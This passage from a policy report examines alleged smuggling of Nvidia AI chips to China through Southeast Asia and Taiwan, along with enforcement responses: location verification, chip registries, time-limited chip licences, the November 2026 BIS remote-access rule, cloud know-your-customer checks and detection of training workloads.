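Together, these facts should have prompted questions from anyone who read the ownership records and the accounts, though none of them proves diversion. New companies often have little money, and Chinese firms commonly rented computing power abroad at the time. Asking who is paying for the chips and who will use them is probably more informative than asking where a company is registered, since owners can change the registration in a day.

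The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave the official chronology in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation.

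Nvidia's list did not bind other companies, and McGuire says Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, possibly including Aivres, the American affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. Sellers can supply Aivres without a licence because US export controls don't prohibit sales of AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. A shared list of suspect buyers would have made it harder for Megaspeed to replace Nvidia as a supplier, though suppliers might also have refused innocent companies because of a rumour.

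On 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) quotes the BIS filing, which cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *US blacklists Megaspeed* that BIS usually refuses licences for sales to listed companies, which also struggle to get spare parts and updates for equipment they already have.

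The delay caused a dispute inside the government. Stanciuc reports that four departments had wanted the listing for months, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce "has the pen". The news site Axios reported that Bessent had confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about it at the White House, which Commerce denies. Officials sometimes have good reasons to wait, such as protecting a criminal investigation, but Senator Pete Ricketts says Commerce has not yet explained the delay to Congress.

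Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all relevant laws. The American and Singaporean investigations were still under way when BIS added the company to the Entity List, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). A listing requires only a judgement about risk, and no court has found that Megaspeed diverted chips.

### Shipping records and labels

Customs officers mostly see documents and boxes. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) summarises prosecutions of 14 people. The records include guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence. In a Los Angeles case, the shipments were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, and their paperwork appeared valid. Neither destination required a licence at the time, so customs officers had little reason to stop the shipments.

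Houston prosecutors allege that a warehouse removed Nvidia's markings and relabelled the goods with a brand that did not exist. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four people in a Tampa case. Prosecutors say the nominal buyer was a property company that had never completed a property deal. A seller could have spotted such a buyer with an internet search, which is why prosecutors and regulators put so much weight on what sellers ask buyers.

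Sellers can also refuse to supply smugglers. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes three people who allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company to send to China through Thailand. The company's staff determine whether such a scheme goes any further.

In Taiwan, prosecutors allege that some of those staff took part. On 24 August 2026 they charged nine people, including a manager at Nvidia and two people from Super Micro, over exports of servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) gives the prosecutors' figures:

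| Route | Servers |
|---|---|
| Through Indonesia | 50 |
| Directly to mainland China | 16 |
| Through Japan, then Hong Kong | 8 |
| Stopped, still in Taiwan | 56 |

On these figures, 74 of the 130 servers, or 57%, reached China. With eight chips in each, that would be 592 chips.

According to the prosecutors' document, company staff must visit the customer when an order exceeds eight high-end servers. If the eight servers that went through Japan were a single order, they would have fallen just within that limit, though this may be a coincidence. Buyers can avoid an inspection threshold by splitting their orders, just as developers can avoid a compute threshold by splitting training runs, so sellers should add up related orders.

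Prosecutors describe the Nvidia manager as the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips, and want the maximum five-year sentence for the manager and three other defendants. They also allege that some defendants created fake websites and falsified information. Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations. Super Micro said that the two people were former employees and that its cooperation had led to their arrests.

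A company can rely less on one manager's honesty by having a second person, who earns nothing from the sale, approve large orders. That would not help if both were dishonest, but a scheme that needs more people is harder to keep secret.

### Inspections and dummy servers

The largest American case is against three people linked to Super Micro. Prosecutors filed a sealed indictment in Manhattan on 17 March 2026, and the court unsealed it two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The defendants are Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Steven Chang, then general manager of its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

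The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives at a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use, and that the company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. It also alleges that the defendants and the executives prepared false records to get the orders past Super Micro's compliance staff, and that a freight company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

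The company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in total, but news reports often give this figure as the value of the diverted servers alone. The indictment gives a value for diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went to China. At an assumed $500,000 a server, this would be about 1,020 servers, or 8,160 chips. If each chip were as fast as an H100 and ran at 40% of its peak speed, together they could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 36 days.

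Super Micro's compliance staff inspected the buyer's servers in August 2025 and counted 2,107, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. They also allege in the indictment that one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia. If so, the audit's independence was in question as well as its method.

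Commerce Department officials planned their own inspection that December. Surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of the same replicas the day before, including by swapping serial-number stickers. Prosecutors also say Sun answered questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

The inspectors could have learned more from switching on a few machines than from counting all of them. If a share f of the servers is fake and an inspector tests n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one fake is

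1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the machines were fake, testing 60 would find at least one fake about 95% of the time. If all of them were fake, testing one would be enough. The inspector has to choose which machines to test, since a seller or buyer could pick real ones. A working server can also report the identity stored inside each of its chips, which is harder to transfer than a sticker.

Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, which include conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, reports that he entered the plea on 8 October 2026, while EconoTimes describes a plea agreement dated 12 November. He must give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask, and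 is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). He is due in court in May 2027. Chang is still at large. Sun's plea settles only his own guilt, and a defence lawyer will point out that a cooperating witness hopes for a shorter sentence.

### Nvidia's account

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions from House members in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December 2026 and appeared before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told the committee's chairman he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China. But he maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

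In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) says he believes Nvidia has never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting or would divert them to China. He says he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia will continue to investigate. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect Alice Huang, with whom he had a personal relationship, of links to Chinese intelligence. He says he had not believed she was a spy and had never given her confidential information.

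Huang's statement covers only what Nvidia believed, not what it could have found out. US export regulations treat a company as knowing something if it was aware of a high probability that it was true, and officials can infer that awareness if the company deliberately avoided the facts. The warning signs at Megaspeed therefore matter even if everyone at Nvidia thought it was an ordinary customer. It's also unclear whether Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed because of its own screening or because of the government's request for records the month before.

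Senators did not learn how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. McGuire calls Huang's answers on this "evasive and noncommittal" and says Huang argued that he could not be held accountable for who his customers sold to. McGuire is not neutral, since he was one of 15 signatories to a letter in November urging the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had deliberately ignored diversion, as *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reports. The same article cites a source who said Nvidia was not the target of any existing national security investigation.

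The committee's leaders were critical from the start. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, demanding that Nvidia preserve every relevant document. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of boosting profits at the expense of national security and asked why the government had let him.

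Nvidia has created two posts, chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has formed a committee to oversee national security and export controls. Huang said that no company could stop smuggling by itself. That seems right, since Nvidia often sells to server makers and has no direct contract with later buyers. But Nvidia knows more than anyone else about the first sale, and the government could require it and its customers to report where the chips go next.

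### How many chips have reached China

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to infer the number from incomplete public evidence.

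*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* cites a more recent estimate from Epoch AI that smuggled chips equal at least 25% of those Chinese AI companies obtained legally, or at least 20% of the combined total. The article adds that the true figure may be far larger.

The percentage is hard to compare from year to year. If BIS licensed large numbers of H200s, the legal total would rise and the smuggled share would fall, even if smugglers moved as many chips as before. The estimate also doesn't cover chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which never have to cross a border.

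Court records give a minimum for particular schemes. If the Manhattan allegations are true, and assuming the server price above, one group diverted roughly 8,000 chips in about three weeks. If it had diverted everything it bought, the total would be about 40,000 over two years. This makes the bottom of the CNAS range look too low, at least as a guide to 2025. But prosecutors tend to pursue the largest schemes they find, so it would be wrong to multiply that figure by a guessed number of undiscovered groups.

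A better estimate would come from comparing the number of chips Nvidia has sold with the number that inspectors can find in working data centres. McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to find out how many chips went to each data centre in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. Until they do, Congress is choosing penalties and controls without knowing how large the problem is.

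### Who does the inspecting

BIS has few people for this work. Researchers at CNAS have noted that it had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia. The Manhattan case and Megaspeed both involved Southeast Asia, as did 50 of the 74 servers that reached China in the Taiwanese case. An inspector abroad also needs the host government's cooperation, as in the joint visit to Megaspeed.

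The Commerce and Justice departments describe their record as extremely strong. Their joint statement cites 17 people charged in six investigations under the Trump administration, and monetary penalties across export-control cases that are 18 times as high as under President Biden. These figures show that officials are pursuing more or larger cases, but not what share of smugglers gets caught. A few very large penalties could also account for most of the increase in penalties.

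More inspectors would help only if they did more than count boxes. Officials would also need to act faster on what inspectors found. Megaspeed could still buy from some suppliers for 17 months after BIS agents had interviewed its chief executive. Temporarily halting shipments to a company under investigation would reduce that delay. The government would have to justify or lift the halt by a deadline, which would have to be short because the halt would be unfair to an innocent company.

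### Checking a chip's location from its replies

An inspector may visit a data centre once a year, but a chip could confirm its location every day. The usual proposal for location verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number using a secret key stored inside it, and sends the result back.
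3. The landmark checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, which shows that this particular chip's key produced the reply.
4. The landmark measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply, and calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. The message has to go to the chip and back, so

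distance ≤ 300,000 km/s × round-trip time / 2

If the round trip takes 1 millisecond, the chip is at most 150 km from the landmark. Light travels about a third more slowly in ordinary optical fibre, which reduces the limit to about 100 km. A cautious inspector would use the larger number, because some radio links are faster than fibre.

Suppose an operator says its chips are in Singapore. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km away, so a signal from a Singapore landmark would take at least about 17 milliseconds to reach Shenzhen and return. A reply after 3 milliseconds would place the chip within 450 km of the landmark and rule out Shenzhen.

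A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. A chip that replies after 40 milliseconds could be in Shenzhen, or in Singapore on a busy network. Cables also rarely follow a straight line, which adds delay, as does the time the chip needs to calculate its signature. These delays enlarge the estimated area but cannot make a distant chip look close. Using several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must lie within the maximum distance calculated for each one.

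The method is therefore good at showing that a chip is still in the right region if there is a landmark nearby. It is less useful close to a border, where a few dozen kilometres may separate a permitted site from a forbidden one, and it cannot identify a building. A check on exports to China doesn't usually need such precision, since most of the permitted data centres are far from China.

Timing also cannot show who is using the chip or what for. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, every reply will correctly place the chips in Malaysia. A chip that does not reply could be in China, in storage or broken, so someone still has to go and look. The less secure the secret key is, the less the result can be trusted.

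Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software of this type, which estimates a chip's location partly from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. In his Senate statement, Huang said that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence, a technology to help detect and prevent smuggling. He did not say how many chips it covered or whether it had found any smuggled ones. Optional software can help honest operators prove that they still have their chips, but a smuggler has no reason to install it.

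The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification for advanced chips that need an export licence. It would also require sellers to report to BIS any credible evidence that chips have been diverted. Members of the House committee on China have pressed for stronger chip tracking. A mandate would help mainly with future sales, because most chips already in use lack the features needed.

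A mandate should also specify what happens after a failed check, including how long the operator has to reply before anyone investigates. A week allows for a brief network fault, but six months would leave enough time to move the chips elsewhere.

### Chip registries

A registry would record who holds each chip and where. The manufacturer would enter each chip when it left the factory, and buyers and sellers would report later transfers. Owners would also report broken or scrapped chips. An official could then compare the chips registered to a company with those that inspectors found.

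Exporters already have to keep records for five years, but each company keeps its own, so investigators have to request them one company at a time, as they did with Nvidia in May 2025. A registry would have made it much easier to answer the senators' question about how many chips Megaspeed received, including those from other suppliers.

The alleged sticker swaps in the Super Micro case are a reason to identify each chip in the registry by its internal key and use the label on the box only for convenience. Location checks would then identify chips by the same key. Without these checks, the registry would contain only what the last owner reported, and a dishonest owner could report that chips were still in the warehouse after moving them.

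Complying with a registry would take little work for a company with one large data centre but would be tedious for a reseller that handles small orders from many customers. The registry would also hold commercially sensitive information and chip locations that would be useful to a thief or a foreign intelligence service. Governments could reduce both problems by registering only the most powerful chips and publishing totals but not addresses.

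### Time-limited operating licences

A location check can reveal that a chip is missing, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. Some researchers want to build chips that need regular permission to operate. Each chip would hold a usage allowance that falls with every calculation. When the allowance ran out, the chip would stop until it received a new licence signed by the authority in charge. The authority could refuse to renew a missing chip's licence.

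An H100 running at full speed performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in 30 days, so an allowance of that size would last at least a month. A smuggled chip would have a short useful life, and buyers would presumably pay less for it. A larger allowance would give honest operators more protection against a lost connection or a delayed renewal, but also give smugglers more time to use the chips.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three designs. The first spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block checks the licence and can disable part of the circuitry. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Someone tampering with the chip would have to defeat many blocks, but the blocks are physically exposed.

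The second design puts a separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors everything entering and leaving the AI chip. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but it is also a single point of failure. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the design would slow the chip.

The third option adapts counters that the H100 already has to measure its own performance. This is the cheapest option but also the weakest against a determined opponent, because Nvidia designed the counters to find faults. The study suggests using them first with cooperative domestic companies and developing the enclosed processor for international agreements.

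The study cites a finding that no working prototypes of these mechanisms exist, and an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them. Deploying them widely enough would take about another four years. Even if work had begun in December 2026, the system would not be in place until sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Foreign buyers might also refuse chips that another government could switch off, or fear that the chips contained backdoors.

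### Rewards for informants

Warehouse workers, accountants and drivers may know more about a smuggling scheme than an inspector can learn in a visit. The rewards in the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act might persuade them to report it, depending partly on the amount.

The US securities regulator pays informants between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in large cases. The same share of the $8.5 million criminal fine that IBM's Russian subsidiary paid in 1998 would be $850,000 to $2.55 million, enough to tempt an employee who risked losing their career by informing. For the $20,000 penalty on the man who arranged transport in the same affair, the reward would be $2,000 to $6,000.

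Rewards based on fines are therefore weakest against shell companies, which have no money to pay the fines. A government could instead pay a fixed amount for each recovered chip, or for information that stopped a shipment. At the prices Chinese buyers were paying in late 2026, even a $100,000 reward for a recovered B300 server would be small compared with the smuggler's profit. Officials would need to check tips carefully, because a generous reward also encourages false reports about competitors and former employers.

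## Checking who rents computing power and what they run

Tracking where chips are does not show whose jobs they run, so somebody also has to check who rents them and, where possible, what the renters are running.

### Why renting weakened the limit on owning chips

Officials designed export controls for things that cross borders. In January 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and it took the same position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Shipping a computer abroad or letting foreigners download software counted as an export, but letting them use the same software on a remote server did not, provided they received no code or controlled technology. A Malaysian data centre could therefore run a Chinese company's jobs on chips that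 nobody could have sent to that company without a licence.

Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, a post on a vendor's blog, says that Chinese firms used more than 2,300 banned Blackwell chips through offshore rentals. If each chip scored 36,000 TPP, as Nvidia's GB200 does, the total would be about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the ceiling BIS later set.

A customer who rents chips avoids the smuggler's prices and the risk of seizure at the border. But the owner of the machines can disconnect the customer within minutes, whereas nobody can switch off a smuggled chip. An American official might reasonably prefer that a Chinese developer rent chips rather than smuggle them, as long as the owner knows who the customer is and has some reason to act on that knowledge. Before November 2026, the law gave owners little reason to find out who their customers were.

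Before BIS closed the gap, Representative Michael Lawler introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to extend export controls to cloud computing. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI firms legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, after Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model drew attention to the practice. The act had not become law by mid-November. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the House had passed it and that senators were working on several other export-control bills.

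The act would bring the cloud service itself under export controls. The rule BIS issued in November works indirectly, by controlling the supply of chips to data centres that serve certain customers. Wiley notes that the rule narrows the old position on cloud computing without entirely reversing it.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The rule came out on 16 November and took effect three days later. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. It is unusual for other bodies to write a BIS rule, and *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen it happen before.

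Under its main provision, anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that will give covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP, roughly the capacity of 758 H100s. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, which includes China and, for this purpose, Hong Kong. Indirect access counts too, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by renting to a local reseller that passes the capacity on to a Chinese developer. BIS decides applications case by case.

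Because TPP measures capacity, the threshold doesn't depend on how long a rental lasts. A company that rents 11 million TPP for a year stays below it, while one that rents 22 million for a weekend seems to exceed it, even though the first company gets about 90 times as much computing.

Linked data centres count as one, so two linked sites that each supply 7 million TPP to Chinese customers would together exceed the threshold. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider serving covered customers separately from other customers.

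The rule also applies when the use of a chip changes. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia buys chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese developer. If the rental exceeds the threshold, whoever holds the chips needs a licence at that point, even if they had no part in the original purchase. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the rule. US rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a little American technology, but Morrison Foerster says that exemption does not apply here.

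According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must look for any direct or indirect ownership or control of their customers by people in the covered countries. This is broader than the test for a licence. A Singaporean company with a 20% Chinese shareholder is not covered by the licence requirement if its ultimate parent is Singaporean, but the data centre must still identify that shareholder and should ask how much influence the shareholder has.

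Operators that already served covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". That threat should work on an operator that plans to expand or will soon need newer chips, but it is weaker against one that already has all the chips it wants.

Commercial recommendation systems are exempt. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) adds that the customer must use the access only for that purpose and that the exemption comes with reporting duties. Exclusive use will be hard to check. ByteDance, for example, runs recommendation systems and also develops AI models, and both can use the same chips.

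A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who rents computing power from the customer. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, don't need the licence if the supplier files reports, which Stan says are monthly. Commerce also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, stricter licensing or a lower status in the American export-control system.

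The rule does not appear to cover chips that never leave the United States. A Chinese company that rents computing power from a data centre in Virginia causes no export, re-export or foreign transfer of chips. Closing that gap would probably require a law like the Remote Access Security Act, or a duty on American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers.

### Whether the threshold counts one customer or all of them

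BIS's explanation of the rule is ambiguous about whose computing counts towards the 12 million TPP. It refers in one place to access for "an entity" headquartered in a covered country and elsewhere to "companies". Wiley's summary uses the singular and Morrison Foerster's uses the plural. The word "aggregate" doesn't resolve the ambiguity, since it could mean adding up chips or customers.

If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 5 million TPP from one data centre, none of them exceeds the threshold alone, but together they use 15 million. If the threshold applies to each tenant separately, an operator could rent 10 million TPP to each of ten Chinese tenants and never need a licence. If it applies to their combined use, a small start-up that wanted 50 H100s might find that other tenants had already used up the allowance.

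Counting all covered customers together fits the rule's purpose better, because it stops a developer from dividing a large rental among companies that look unrelated. It is also the safer assumption for an operator, because if the combined total is below the threshold, the operator is below it on either reading. Companies can use their comments, due by 19 January 2027, to ask BIS to clarify the point.

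### Industry's objections and China's response

Much of the immediate cost has fallen on data centres in Southeast Asia. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarises figures from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, which was tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that operators or customers had delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. Nvidia reportedly told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold. Some of the delayed business may return once BIS starts to grant licences.

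Operators also have legal complaints. BIS has made contestable statements about earlier rentals, so those who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions may now be accused of having broken the rules all along.

The five-country provision also gives local firms a reason to complain. A Malaysian cloud company must wait for a licence, while an American competitor nearby can receive the same chips with only a report. The best defence of this arrangement is that officials can usually find out who owns a large American company, whereas Megaspeed's ownership changed just before it began buying chips. But the arrangement also gives American firms a commercial advantage, and host governments may see that as its real purpose.

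China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November without naming any, and Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights. The rule had come out the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. ABC News reports that Trump suggested his Commerce Secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If so, how strictly officials enforce the new rule may also depend on those relations.

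SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train their models at home and run them overseas. It also says that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have already reached China. Some buyers also have a lawful alternative, because the January 2026 policy made licensed sales of H200s possible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese buyers could get just under a million H200s. That would be about 1,300 times the capacity that a foreign data centre can now rent to covered companies without a licence.

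The institute also points out that the United States has little leverage once the chips and their users are both in China. Strict limits on renting chips abroad could therefore move computing to China, where American officials are least able to check it. The rule still makes sense for Blackwell chips, which BIS does not normally allow Chinese companies to buy, but the two policies are hard to reconcile for H200s.

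### The cloud provider's role

Cloud providers already know who pays for their machines, which ones each customer uses and for how long, while a regulator cannot watch every tenant in every data centre. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues therefore argue that providers should have legal duties to help enforce AI rules. Providers would protect models and machines from theft, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers say about their work, and cut off those who break the rules. The paper argues that providers could estimate the type and size of many jobs from information they mostly hold already, without reading customers' data.

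Providers also have a financial motive to overlook warning signs. Renting out 758 H100s for a year would bring in about $20 million, at an assumed price of $3 an hour for each chip. A salesperson with a tenant of that size has little reason to question an implausible answer. The law can counter this by making providers liable for careless checks.

In January 2024 BIS proposed to make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers. The proposal mainly targeted hackers who rented American servers under false names. Providers and their foreign resellers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and to verify the identities of customers and their owners. They would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, a requirement that came from President Biden's Executive Order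 14110.

BIS had not finalised the proposal when President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Heim and Fist's paper had used the order as its main example of how providers could start keeping records for the government, so their scheme lost its best prospect in the United States too. The November 2026 rule revives part of the idea. According to ABC News, it requires overseas data centres serving companies in the covered countries to identify their end users. This requirement applies only to some customers and is mainly meant to enforce a limit on China, whereas the 2024 proposal would have covered foreign customers from any country.

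### A know-your-customer procedure

Know-your-customer checks come from banking, where they are meant to stop criminals from moving money under false names. BIS already requires checks against unauthorised remote access as a condition of its January 2026 export licences. A full procedure for a cloud provider would have seven steps.

1. Identify the customer. The provider collects the company's registration number, its address, the name of a responsible person and the source of payment, then compares them with outside records. A scan of a certificate proves little, and the account may be stolen.
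2. Find the ultimate owner. The provider follows each layer of shareholders until it reaches the people, government or widely held company in control.
3. Record the purpose. "AI research" is too vague to check later. "Training a speech model for call centres on 64 chips until March" gives the provider something to compare with what happens.
4. Add up the scale. The total should include the customer's other accounts, its sister companies and anything it rents through resellers.
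5. Monitor for changes. A new owner, a sudden tenfold increase or a different kind of job should restart the earlier steps.
6. Report what the law requires, to an office that will read it. The report should say what the provider observed and keep this apart from what it suspects.
7. Limit or refuse service. The provider can hold back an expansion while it asks questions, and close the account if the answers are false or the law forbids the rental.

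Finding the ultimate owner is often the hardest step. The 2024 proposal defined an owner as someone who holds at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it. Suppose a businesswoman in Shenzhen owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 40% of a cloud customer in Singapore. A provider that only multiplied percentages would miss her, because her share of the customer is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. But she controls the holding company's entire 40% stake, which may be enough to control the customer if the other shareholders are small and scattered.

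A provider can check what it knows about a customer against the amount of computing power the customer requests. If a company asks for far more than it could afford, the provider should find out who is paying, because an investor who covers the whole bill may also be the real user.

The full procedure would be excessive for a student who rents one chip for an afternoon. A provider could check everyone's identity and payment, but ask about owners and purposes only above, for example, 1 million TPP, or about 63 H100s. This threshold is a twelfth of the American one, which leaves a margin for customers who grow or hold several accounts. It would miss harmful work that needs little computing, but no affordable ownership check would find most of that work.

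### Why most flags are wrong

Providers with many customers need an automatic first screen, and even an accurate one will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 50 of a provider's 100,000 customers are harmful, and the screen catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 45 harmful customers and about 1,000 innocent ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All customers | 50 | 99,950 |
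| Flagged | 45 | about 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 98,950 |

The share of flags that are right is

45 / (45 + 1,000) ≈ 4%

A provider that closed every flagged account would cut off about 22 harmless customers for each harmful one. The screen is still useful because it reduces the number of customers to review from 100,000 to 1,045 and raises the proportion who are harmful from one in 2,000 to about one in 23.

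Making the screen more sensitive would hardly raise the share of flags that are right. Even if it caught all 50 harmful customers, that share would be just under 5% at the same rate of false alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise it to about 31%. The false alarm rate matters more because harmless customers vastly outnumber harmful ones.

The second stage of review needs different evidence to separate the 45 from the 1,000. If the first screen flagged a customer because its payments came through Hong Kong, rechecking the payments adds nothing. A reviewer could ask for ownership documents, call the person named as responsible, or compare the stated purpose with the pattern of use. At three hours a case, the 1,045 reviews would take two people about a year.

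Suppose reviewers confirm 95% of the harmful cases and wrongly uphold 2% of the harmless ones. They would decide against about 43 harmful customers and 20 harmless ones, so roughly two-thirds of those decisions would be right. That is much better than 4%, but the 20 harmless customers could still lose their accounts. Before closing an account, the provider should give the customer reasons and a chance to reply, unless a warning would let a serious offender destroy evidence or move elsewhere. It should also set itself a deadline for deciding, because a start-up can fail while it waits.

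About seven harmful customers would escape, five because the screen never flagged them and two because reviewers cleared them. Random checks are a poor way to find the five, because a provider that examined 1,000 unflagged accounts would have only about a 5% chance of finding any of them. Tips from staff, victims and other providers are more likely to help.

Nobody knows how many customers are harmful, so these figures are illustrative. If there were 500 instead of 50, about 31% of the same screen's flags would be correct. Providers could learn the real proportion by recording how each review ended, and regulators should ask for those records before they demand more flags.

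### Telling training from running a model

Workload classification uses physical differences between computing jobs to give the provider evidence that does not depend on the customer's word. Running a model passes data forward through its weights to produce an answer. Training also works backwards from the error in the answer to calculate how each weight should change. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) puts the arithmetic of this backward pass at about twice that of the forward pass. A training step therefore takes around three times as much arithmetic as running the model on the same data, and uses more energy. Training also tends to repeat the same cycle for hours or weeks, whereas the load on a chatbot rises and falls with the number of people using it.

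The study tested whether these differences show up in readings that Nvidia chips already provide. Once a second, the researchers recorded nine of them:

- how busy the processor and the memory were, and how much memory was in use
- the chip's power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- the rates at which the chip sent and received data.

These readings do not contain the customer's code, data or model weights, and taking them does not noticeably slow the job. A rival method that uses more detailed measurements adds 12 to 53 times the original running time, which no commercial provider would accept.

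Rahman and Tajdari collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200. Of these runs, 867 trained an AI model, 352 ran a finished one and 185 did something else, such as scientific simulation, video processing or cryptocurrency mining. The researchers then built a classifier from 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to the readings, such as whether average power exceeds some level, and the trees' combined votes determine whether the job is classified as training.

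The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of ordinary jobs, recognising 98.9% of training runs and mislabelling 3.1% of other jobs as training. It was almost as accurate with five seconds of readings as with thirty. When the researchers disguised training, the classifier still caught most of it, but its accuracy on the hardest unfamiliar cases was only 43% to 87%.

Accuracy can also fall on new hardware. A classifier trained on one type of data-centre chip usually scored above 90% on another, but one trained on consumer chips often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. A provider would need to collect new training examples whenever it installed a new generation of chips. The largest test used only eight chips, about a hundredth of the number of H100s that the American threshold allows, and a cluster of thousands may behave differently.

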